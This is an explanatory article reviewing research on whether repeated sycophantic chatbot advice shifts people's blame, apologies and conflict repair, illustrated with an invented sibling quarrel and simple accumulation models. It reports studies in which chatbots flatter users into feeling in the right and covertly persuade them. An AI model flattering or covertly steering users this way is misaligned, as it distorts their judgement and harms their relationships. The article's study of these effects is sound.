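# How to study whether months of AI advice change people's sense of blame, apology and conflict repair

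## What would it mean for chatbot advice to change how people judge their own conduct?

Many people now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about quarrels with partners, relatives and colleagues, and the answers tend to favour the person asking. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study how this affects people, mostly by looking at a single conversation. It is harder to find out whether months of such advice change how people assign blame, whether they apologise and how they make up. No published study appears to have measured all three repeatedly over months.

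In an invented case, Hanna and her brother Paul look after their elderly father. Every Sunday evening from January through June, Hanna tells a chatbot about the week's quarrel, usually one with Paul. In the first week, she had promised to drive their father to a hospital appointment and forgot. The hospital had changed the date at two days' notice, Paul had to leave work to go instead, and that night he shouted at her on the phone. Hanna tells the chatbot all of this. It replies that she has a lot to deal with, that anyone could have missed a changed date, and that Paul had no right to raise his voice.

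### Blame, apology and repair

The reply could affect how Hanna divides responsibility between herself, Paul and circumstances, which is her *blame attribution*. If she had 100 points of blame to share out, she might give herself 60, Paul 25 and the hospital 15 before the conversation, and 40, 45 and 15 afterwards. The reply could also affect whether she apologises to Paul, and it could affect *conflict repair*, which is wider than an apology. Repair could include Hanna taking over the next two hospital trips, Paul answering her calls again, and the two of them agreeing to keep a shared calendar.

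Guilt, apology and repair don't always change together. Hanna may feel less guilty after talking to the chatbot but still apologise to Paul because their father hates it when they fight. She may feel so guilty that she avoids Paul for a month. She may apologise in a way that makes matters worse, or make up with him without apologising, by turning up with the car. A researcher who measured only guilt would misread all of these cases.

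Studies also have to separate what people intend from what they do, because someone can fully intend to ring a relative and then not do it. *Repair intention* is a stated willingness to apologise, put things right or behave differently. *Repair behaviour* is what Hanna then did, whether she reports it, Paul reports it or someone observed it.

*Moral self-perception* is how a person judges their own conduct (how far they were at fault) and character (how decent they are). It changes more slowly than their view of a single quarrel. By June, Hanna might still admit that she was partly to blame in each quarrel, yet have come to think of herself as the reasonable one in the family.

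A fall in self-blame is not harmful in itself. If Hanna has spent years taking the blame for her brother's temper, her drop from 60 points to 40 may be a correction. To call the change a distortion, a researcher needs an independent view of who was at fault, for instance from Paul or from outsiders who read both accounts.

### What makes advice sycophantic

A *sycophantic AI* is a chatbot that affirms the user's actions and views whether or not this is warranted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, describe sycophancy as a tendency to "excessively agree with, flatter, or validate users". The excess is hard to see in any one exchange. In a week when Paul insults Hanna for no reason, a sycophantic chatbot and a fair one would both take her side, but only the sycophantic one would also take her side in the weeks when she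 was wrong.

Researchers therefore need something to compare it with. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) instructed one chatbot to support the user's views and another, the *neutral AI*, to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In two of their five main studies, they added a challenging chatbot, which questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. They included the neutral version because affirmation and challenge may each have their own effects. If Hanna's group heard only praise and the other group heard only criticism, a difference between the groups could come from either the praise or the criticism.

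Advice could also push people towards seeing more of their own part. A neutral chatbot might ask Hanna what Paul's afternoon had been like. An earlier version of the research by Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), offers a hint of how this could work. Replies from the sycophantic chatbot were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective than replies from the non-sycophantic one. This comparison of the texts was exploratory, so it doesn't establish the mechanism.

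Some users ask chatbots for criticism. One respondent to the survey behind Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) said they had described a relationship to the chatbot and asked, "what did I do wrong?" Another, who mostly confided negative opinions of other people, wrote that the AI gave advice on getting along with them. A study of long-term effects should therefore be able to detect a rise in apologies as readily as a fall.

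### Why one conversation cannot settle a question about months

A *cumulative effect* is a change produced by repeated conversations that exceeds, or outlasts, the effect of one. Suppose Hanna gives herself 20 fewer points of blame after each Sunday's conversation, but the effect wears off by Wednesday. After 26 weeks, she has had 26 short-lived effects and nothing has built up. She would show a cumulative effect if, before opening the chatbot in June, she gave herself 35 points for a fresh quarrel when she would have given herself 60 for a similar one in January. She would also show one if her judgements stayed lenient for weeks after she stopped using the chatbot, even if they were no more lenient than after the first Sunday. If a researcher asks her straight after a conversation, her answer will reflect both that evening's effect and whatever has built up since January.

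Experiments on single conversations cannot separate an immediate effect from a lasting change in how people judge their own conduct. Their findings on the immediate effect also differ. Cheng and colleagues found people less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict, while Ibrahim and colleagues found no added blame for the other party. Even consistent results would not show whether an effect lasts, because a lot happens between conversations.

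A twenty-minute experiment can't measure how conversations with other people alter a chatbot's influence over time. Ibrahim and colleagues note that friends, family and partners can offer the honest reflection that a sycophantic chatbot leaves out, which may reduce its effect. Hanna's husband, for example, may tell her on Monday that she did forget the appointment. But the researchers add that this protection could weaken, because someone used to unconditional affirmation may find conversations with people less satisfying and seek them out less. If Hanna stops telling her husband about the quarrels, he can't correct her account of them.

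The advice itself may also change over time. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, said in the Scientific American article *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer a person interacts with a model. In the same article, the social psychologist Anat Perry argued that hearing unwelcome things from real people, though unpleasant, teaches us how to get on with others. If Perry is right, the harm would come from missing those lessons, and it might take months to become measurable. Both remarks are reasons to run a long study, but they aren't evidence of what it would find.

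Repairing a conflict takes time and involves another person. Hanna may not apologise for three weeks, or Paul may apologise first, so right after she talks to the chatbot, a researcher can only ask her what she intends to do.

### How many people ask chatbots for personal advice

Only a minority of people share Hanna's habit, but it isn't rare, and estimates of how common it is depend on the question asked. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever used chatbots "for emotional support or advice" for *Americans and AI 2026*. Ten percent said yes, which is 20% of those who use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), a chart from the same survey, shows that the share is about twice as high among adults under 30 as among all adults.

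More people say yes when the question leaves out the word "emotional". In March, Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 US adults for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 15% said they had used AI tools for "personal advice". In April, YouGov surveyed 1,082 US adult citizens online for *AI Usage* (2026), and 25% said they had at some time used AI to "get advice on a personal matter". Half said they had not and would not consider it. These results do not show that use grew over time, because the questions differ and YouGov drew its respondents from people who had signed up to take surveys online, who may well be readier to try a chatbot than people who answer the phone.

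The question closest to Hanna's situation comes from a May 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina. The survey found that 27% of US adult internet users had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven social, emotional or personal purposes. One of these purposes was amusing oneself, so the 27% can include people who used AI only for fun. Within this group, 38%, or about one in ten of all adult internet users, had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices. In the same group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, and 35% said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

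British figures show the same pattern. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, for which the questionnaire gave the example "talking through relationship problems". Because our question is about months of advice, how often people seek this support matters more than whether they have ever sought it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third of whom had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Perhaps one person in twelve resembles Hanna, and not all of these people discuss quarrels with AI.

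Gottfried and colleagues also asked chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt their relationships with other people. Most (72%) said neither, while 13% said they help and 15% said they hurt. But the question covers all chatbot use, including for work and recipes. It also relies on people noticing changes in themselves, and someone whose sense of blame had drifted over half a year might not notice.

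### How researchers could tell

Ideally, a researcher would rerun Hanna's six months without the chatbot. The nearest substitute is an *experiment*, in which researchers decide who gets which advice by *random assignment*, in effect a coin toss for each participant. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in temper, marital happiness and things nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the advice if it is larger than chance would produce.

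What an experiment can show depends on its *control group*, the group used for comparison. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Comparing the sycophantic group with the neutral group isolates the effect of affirmation, while comparing it with the group that had no chatbot tests the effect of the whole experience, including writing about one's problems every other day.

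Researchers often report the size of a difference as *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

In the same study, the neutral group averaged 5.70 on a seven-point question about satisfaction with their social interactions, and the sycophantic group averaged 5.51. The standard deviation was a little under one point, so the 0.19-point gap gives a d of 0.20, which researchers usually call small. If answers in both groups follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the neutral group would outscore a person picked at random from the sycophantic group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. An effect of this size would be invisible in Hanna alone, though it could still matter across millions of users.

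Many studies let people use chatbots as they like and only observe them. In these studies, it is easy to mistake differences between people for changes within a person. Suppose Hanna gives herself 50 points of blame in weeks when she talks to the chatbot at length and 65 in weeks when she barely uses it, while her colleague Stefan never uses it and gives himself 40. A *between-person* comparison links chatbot use to more self-blame, perhaps because people who worry about their conduct are the ones who seek advice. But Hanna blames herself less in the weeks when she uses the chatbot more. This is a *within-person effect*, the change in a person's outcome when their own use rises or falls. Looking at this effect removes the stable differences between Hanna and Stefan, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot is the cause, since a week in which the other person in a conflict behaves terribly could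 both send Hanna to the chatbot and lower her self-blame.

Observation of this kind takes two main forms. In a *diary study*, people answer a few short questions, often every day for a week or more, so Hanna would report the quarrel while she was still angry. In a *panel study*, people answer a longer survey repeatedly, weeks, months or years apart. This could compare Hanna in January with Hanna in July, but it would depend on her memory for most of the quarrels in between. An experiment can use both methods by assigning chatbots at random, then collecting diary entries and repeated surveys from everyone, including the control group.

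## What does a single conversation do to blame and willingness to repair?

The strongest evidence that one conversation changes how people judge a conflict comes from three experiments with 2,405 US adults, reported by Cheng and colleagues in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. People who received affirming replies felt more in the right, and less willing to make amends, than people who received critical replies. Ibrahim and colleagues found no added blame for the other party, but this may be compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results because their own study used a neutral comparison and asked different questions.

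### Three experiments with a critical comparison

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. In one dilemma, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house at Christmas, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. In another, a 15-year-old tells her mother that her aunt is the one who raised her. Forum readers had found the poster at fault in all four, but OpenAI's model GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either an affirming reply or one that agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person and answered questions as if they were the poster.

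In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn live chat with a chatbot. To take part, they had to recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party or telling a friend's crush about the friend's feelings. More than half of the 1,713 recruits could not recall one. The experiment used two chatbots, both of which ran on GPT-4o and were instructed to stay polite and empathic. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers told one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

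Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether their behaviour was in the right or in the wrong. Repair intention is the average of three ratings of whether participants thought they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again. The table shows how many points the sycophantic group differed from the critical group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

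| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Repair intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects are much smaller for real conflicts than for stories about a stranger's. Readers of a story have only a short account and a verdict to go on, while people discussing their own quarrel remember it and may have talked it over with friends. Hanna, who forgot her father's appointment, is more like the people in the live chat. The interval widths imply live-chat effects of about d = 0.6 for feeling in the right and d = 0.26 for intention to repair. One conversation therefore changed people's view of their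 conduct more than their willingness to repair the conflict.

Repair intention also varied with the kind of conflict. In the live chat, people who had left someone out scored 0.67 points higher than people who had interfered in someone else's business, according to the 2025 version's regression tables. That difference is larger than the one between the two chatbots. A long study in which people bring a new quarrel each week would have to account for the kind of quarrel, because several of the same kind in a row could be mistaken for a change in the person.

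The reply's tone had no detectable effect on blame or willingness to repair. Presenting the reply as written by a person rather than an AI also had no detectable effect, although participants trusted the supposed human more. This suggests that the reply's verdict affected people more than its friendliness or apparent author did.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed the messages participants wrote and found that 75% of the critical group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group. Writing an apology is closer to behaviour than ticking a box. But the recipient was a character in a story, and the researchers had asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong just after showing them a verdict on that question.

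### A null result with a neutral comparison

In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions. The researchers thought the chatbot may have given people a worse opinion of those they had quarrelled with. They tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, which they preregistered by filing their plan before collecting the data. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not increased blame of the other person compared with the neutral one. It also had not reduced *perspective-taking*, the effort to see the conflict as the other person sees it.

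This result appears only in a footnote, but it deserves more weight because it comes from the most direct test so far of whether affirmation shifts blame onto the other party. Cheng and Lee co-wrote both papers, so the result doesn't come from a rival group.

A null result doesn't show that the effect is zero. If the researchers split the 1,099 people evenly between two chatbots, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.17. They would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the live chat's effect on how much people felt they were in the right, but they could easily have missed a d of 0.1.

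### How the comparison changes the estimate

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the opposite side, so their estimates include the effect of criticism as well as that of affirmation. An example with invented averages for feeling in the right shows how much this could matter:

| | Critical chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
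| Case A | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Case B | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

In both cases, the gap between the sycophantic and critical chatbots is 1.0, about what Cheng and colleagues found in the live chat. The gap between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots is 0.9 in case A and 0.2 in case B. In case A, affirmation makes people feel more in the right and criticism does almost nothing. In case B, people already feel fairly sure they are in the right, affirmation adds little to that feeling, and criticism reduces it by 0.8. If individual answers vary as much as they did in the live chat, an experiment with 1,099 people would almost always detect the gap with the neutral chatbot in case A but would miss it nearly half the time in case B.

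The null result on blame fits case B better, though it concerns a different outcome. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, and their procedure included no rating before the conversation, so we can't tell which group moved. Their percentages imply that the critical group in the live chat averaged a little over 4, the midpoint of the scale. After eight turns with a chatbot that treated them as being in the wrong, people were on average undecided about whether they were.

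The right comparison depends on what a researcher wants to know. It makes sense to compare affirming advice with critical advice when the question is what Hanna loses by asking a chatbot instead of a blunt friend, but neutral advice is a better comparison for measuring the effect of affirmation itself. A company deciding whether to make its chatbot less flattering would want to compare the current product with its likely replacement, which would probably be friendly and disagree only some of the time.

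Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot was realistic for its time. When they gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did and far more often than the critical one. Few people would have encountered such a critical chatbot without asking for it. The experiments therefore compare the kind of advice people commonly got with advice they rarely got.

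A neutral chatbot is also hard to build. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. If Hanna explains why she forgot the appointment, and the chatbot offers several views of it without mentioning her promise, she may conclude that she did nothing wrong. The neutral group would then receive some affirmation, and the comparison would understate its effect. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model remove validating language from each neutral reply in a second pass. In their main studies, they also checked that participants noticed the difference between the chatbots. These steps make accidental approval a less likely explanation for the null result but don't rule it out.

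Studies can compare more than two or three kinds of reply. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote replies to conflicts at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. An affirmative reply supports the user to a limited, socially appropriate extent, while a sycophantic one takes the user's side and praises them. About 1,000 people rated the replies, and their ratings of sycophancy rose across the levels as intended. Trust was highest in the middle of the range.

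On this scale, Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with critical ones, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared them with neutral ones. Neither compared them with affirmative replies. That comparison would come closest to isolating the effect of excessive affirmation, because it would show whether Hanna judges herself differently after "you did nothing wrong" than after "you have a lot on your plate, and Paul was left in a difficult spot". Yu and Rau asked people only about the chatbot, not about blame or repair.

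### Feeling in the right without blaming the other person

The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own behaviour, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked how much they blamed the other person. Either answer can change without the other. Suppose Hanna first divides 100 points of blame by giving herself 60, Paul 25 and the hospital 15. After the chatbot emphasises the hospital's late change of date, she gives herself 40, Paul 25 and the hospital 35. She now feels more in the right, as in the first set of experiments, but blames Paul no more than before, as in the null result. A study would need to ask people to divide the blame between all parties to detect this shift, because a single question about either person would not show where the blame had moved.

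Cheng and colleagues suggested that sycophantic replies narrow the user's focus by leaving out the other person's point of view. If so, users should be worse at taking that point of view after talking to a sycophantic AI than after talking to a neutral one, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of this. People may supply the other side's view themselves when the chatbot leaves it out, or the critical chatbot may have prompted them to consider it more than they otherwise would.

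The choice of conflicts could also explain part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues chose imagined dilemmas in which GPT-4o and the forum disagreed, so each reply could make a plausible case. For the live chat, they looked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly to spare participants distress and partly because people can change their minds about such conflicts. These choices make an effect easier to detect, but the results are weaker evidence about a quarrel in which one person is plainly at fault, or one that siblings have been having for twenty years.

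The choice of comparison seems to me the most important of these explanations, because it could produce a large difference even if everything else were the same. No experiment has yet tested it by giving people with the same kinds of conflict a critical, neutral or sycophantic chatbot, then asking all of them about their own conduct, how much the other person is to blame, and how willing they are to repair the conflict.

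### Does it help to know that the chatbot flatters?

Over several months, Hanna might notice that the chatbot nearly always agrees with her. If this made her discount its advice, each conversation should affect her less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They recruited 2,800 people and analysed the answers of 2,610, all of whom discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first identified the chatbot as AI. The second added a warning that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong", and the third also included a warning that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

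The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot's morals slightly less (d of 0.16 to 0.18) and made them a little less inclined to use it again. They did not detectably change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The estimated effects on feeling in the right were all small reductions compared with no label (d of 0.05 to 0.09), and those on willingness to repair were close to zero.

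The researchers had decided in advance that a d below 0.15 would be too small to matter. The data rule out a benefit of that size for repair from the longest warning. The two stronger warnings could still have reduced people's sense of being in the right by slightly more than that threshold, since the intervals extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20. Even a reduction that large would be small compared with the gap of about 0.6 between the sycophantic and critical chatbots in the earlier live chat.

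The result has another possible explanation. Everyone talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the affirmation had changed people's judgements. If affirmation adds little beyond what a neutral chatbot would do, as in case B, the warnings had little to undo. The finding still casts doubt on the idea that users will protect themselves once they learn that a chatbot flatters them. But someone who has watched a chatbot excuse her in twenty quarrels, including a few in which she knew she was wrong, has better grounds for distrust than someone who has read a one-sentence banner.

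### Certainty and self-image

Experiments on political conversations are a useful comparison because they include groups that Cheng and colleagues lacked. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), people discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that questioned those views or one without special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Participants rated their views and certainty before and after the conversation.

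In political conversations, affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeing chatbots made them less so. Both affirmation and criticism therefore contribute to the difference between people who talked to each kind of chatbot. This is some evidence against the most extreme version of case B, in which affirmation has no effect.

The affirming chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. These ratings are closer to how people judge their own character than ratings of a single quarrel are. But a short conversation about gun control gives people little reason to revise their view of their own empathy, so the finding may reflect a passing good mood. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, the sycophantic chatbot did not detectably raise how people rated themselves compared with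 the average person.

How far the political results apply to quarrels is uncertain. In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from facts and found that one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot can bring new facts to a debate on gun control, but its only information about Hanna's quarrel is what she has typed. It could still select from her account, repeating the hospital's mistake and Paul's shouting and leaving out her promise, but nobody has tested whether this has the same effect as new one-sided facts.

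### What happened after the questionnaire

Cheng and colleagues recorded repair intentions within minutes of the conversation and did not check whether participants later apologised. The three statements concern only what participants think they *should* do. The live chat also dealt with past conflicts, so some participants may have apologised years earlier, and a low score from them could mean there was nothing left to repair.

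Both chatbots were instructed not to suggest any action or message unless the user asked about one, which removed one way advice could affect behaviour. Outside an experiment, Hanna might ask for help with a text to Paul and send whatever the chatbot writes. A flattering chatbot that drafts a gracious apology could help the relationship more than a critical one that makes her feel guilty but drafts nothing.

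A follow-up a week later would not have solved the problem on its own, because at the end of the live-chat study the researchers told all participants that the chatbot's stance had been assigned and was not a real judgement of their conduct. This was ethically right, but it gave people a reason to discard the advice before they could act on it. To learn whether Hanna rang her brother on Wednesday, researchers would have to postpone that explanation until they had asked her, and preferably Paul as well.

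## Would small effects add up over months, level off or fade?

Whether small effects add up depends mainly on how much of a chatbot's effect lasts from one week to the next, and nobody has measured this for blame or willingness to apologise. In an experiment on opinions about social media, people kept between 80% and 90% of the change from one week to the next. If blame behaved the same way, the effect of weekly conversations would build up to between five and ten times the effect of one conversation and then level off. But the effect on blame may fade faster, because Hanna has a new quarrel each week and her husband may disagree with the chatbot.

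### A simple model of repeated advice

Suppose each Sunday's conversation makes Hanna's view of her own conduct more lenient by the same amount, b, and that she keeps a share, r, of the previous week's shift. Then:

this week's shift = r × last week's shift + b

If b is 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and r is 0.5, her shift is 0.10 after the first Sunday, 0.15 after the second and 0.175 after the third. It levels off at 0.20, where she loses 0.10 during the week and regains it on Sunday. As long as r is below 1, the shift levels off at b / (1 − r). The table shows the shift right after the conversation in a given week. These numbers illustrate the calculation and are not a forecast.

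| Share kept each week (r) | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 12 | Week 26 | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.60 | never |

The week 1 column is the same in every row, so an experiment with one conversation can estimate b but not r. It would also be hard to tell r = 0.8 from r = 0.9 in a month-long experiment, because the shifts in week 4 are 0.30 and 0.34. By week 26 they are 0.50 and 0.94.

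The value of r also determines how quickly Hanna's shift would fade if she stopped using the chatbot. After four weeks, she would keep about 6% of it if r is 0.5 and 66% if r is 0.9.

The model can't hold for every combination of b and r. If each conversation added 0.6 standard deviations (b), roughly the live chat's effect on how much people felt they were in the right, and people kept 90% of the shift each week (r), the shift would level off at 6 standard deviations. That is about ten points, more than a seven-point scale allows. So either people keep less than 90% each week, or each conversation adds less as they approach the end of the scale.

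For someone with a new quarrel every week, r also depends on both whether a changed judgement lasts and whether it carries over to the next quarrel. In June, Hanna might still blame the hospital for the missed appointment but judge a new quarrel just as she would have in January. In the experiments that come closest to measuring r, people answered questions about the same topics again, so the results show only whether a changed judgement lasts.

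### How long a changed judgement lasts

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promoted a relative who does her job badly. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to change the rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts a third time.

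If someone had first rated an act above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. If the first rating was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness, and the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. At face value, people kept the whole shift for two weeks, which would put r at about 1.

Some of this may be *regression to the mean*. A rating reflects both a settled opinion and chance, so someone who gives an unusually high rating will tend to give a lower one next time, whatever happens in between. Because the chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, regression to the mean would look the same as persuasion.

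Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the ratings of the other four acts in the same way. Those ratings did not change detectably over the five minutes, so the immediate effect of the persuasion looks real. Two weeks later, the comparison ratings that had started above 5 had fallen, which the researchers attributed to regression to the mean. The ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, and the researchers concluded that the persuasion had lasted. But if only the comparison ratings fell, the gap between the two sets narrowed. The paper doesn't report how much of the gap remained, so for leniency r is probably below 1 by an unknown amount.

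The study is also small, and participants judged strangers' acts, in which they had no stake. Even so, the effect didn't reliably extend to how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoer. On the overall measure, the effect on punishment had disappeared after two weeks.

A much larger experiment allows a rough estimate of r. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three US states. In a pilot, they paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to one group that social media is good for mental health and gave the other a balanced account. The groups' opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations during the pilot, 0.10 three weeks later, 0.06 to 0.08 between five and eight weeks later, and 0.03 after about nine weeks.

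These figures imply that people kept between 81% and 90% of the shift each week, depending on the follow-up. With b = 0.10, the shift would level off at roughly 0.5 with the lower rate and 1.0 with the higher. The estimates are also imprecise, and most of the later differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered the pilot.

The most persistent change was on a factual question, whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. The effect of a chatbot that only reworks Hanna's own account could fade faster. Teng and colleagues cite a study by Huang, Kendrick and Yu in which people's conformity to others' opinions lasted no more than three days. If a flattering chatbot's influence is more like conformity than like learning a fact, r could be close to zero.

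### Why eight weeks of persuasion had little effect

After the pilot, Velez and colleagues ran the longest of these chatbot experiments with 3,160 of the participants. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. The weekly surveys showed no detectable effect at any point and no sign of growth. By the end, the chatbot had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation given to another group at the end.

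Participants received very little persuasion, so the experiment is weak evidence that small effects don't add up. Four in ten never saw the chatbot mention basic income. On average, each person had 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and those were mostly about something else. Hanna, by contrast, brings up her quarrel every Sunday, and the whole conversation is about it. The experiment shows that a chatbot rarely gets the chance to push a topic users don't raise themselves, which matters for politics but much less for personal advice.

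Two other results give more direct evidence on whether the effects add up. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The top third later averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations each and the bottom third 0.8, but the top third's opinions did not shift more. The time since the last opening seemed to matter more. The effect was about 0.10 among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, 0.06 among those who had given one within a week, and 0.03 among all participants. This pattern would be expected if the effect of each mention wore off within days. But people who discuss money or work the day before a survey may differ from those who don't, and the researchers warn against reading these comparisons as causal. They had planned another survey four weeks later to see how long the effects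 lasted, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

The chatbot also argued against what people already believed, while a sycophantic one argues for it. Hanna has less reason to resist a chatbot that agrees with her, but if she already feels mostly in the right, that feeling has less room to grow.

### Whether affirmation wears off with repetition

The simple model assumes that the twentieth conversation has as much effect as the first. If Hanna gets used to being told she is right, b will shrink. If b fell by 10% each week while r stayed at 0.9, her shift would peak at 0.39 around weeks 9 and 10, then fall to 0.19 by week 26. A three-month study would find a substantial effect but miss most of the decline.

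People get used to warm chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to chatbots that ranged from cold and formal to warm and friend-like. Participants talked to them every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people tired of the warm chatbots and came to like the cold ones more. The warm chatbots' benefit to mood after each conversation also declined, and a month of use brought no detectable improvement in emotional or social health.

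Warmth isn't the same as sycophancy, however, and Kirk and colleagues did not measure blame. People can also enjoy a chatbot less and still be influenced by it as much. The stronger warning labels described earlier lowered trust in a sycophantic chatbot without detectably changing how people judged their conflicts. Of the measures taken after each session in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, only feeling understood rose over time. Mood and certainty stayed flat or dipped slightly. If certainty is a guide to blame, this counts against effects on blame building up quickly, at least over three weeks.

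### When affirmation leads to more use

Hanna may also start talking to the chatbot more often. If each conversation adds the same amount, her shift would level off at twice the size with two conversations a week instead of one. The effect could be larger if the shift itself leads her to use the chatbot more. Someone who has come to see herself as the reasonable one in the family may enjoy hearing it confirmed.

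Suppose Hanna adds one weekly conversation for every standard deviation by which her judgement has shifted:

this week's shift = r × last week's shift + b × (1 + last week's shift)

With b = 0.10, this feedback loop has the same effect as raising r by 0.10. The increase matters much more when most of the shift already lasts from week to week. If r is 0.5, her shift levels off at 0.25 instead of 0.20. If r is 0.9, it grows by 0.10 every week instead of leveling off, until she reaches the end of the scale or something else intervenes.

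Some evidence supports the first step in this loop. In the live chat reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated their willingness to return to it with similar questions 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the critical one. The preference also appeared when a neutral chatbot was an option. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

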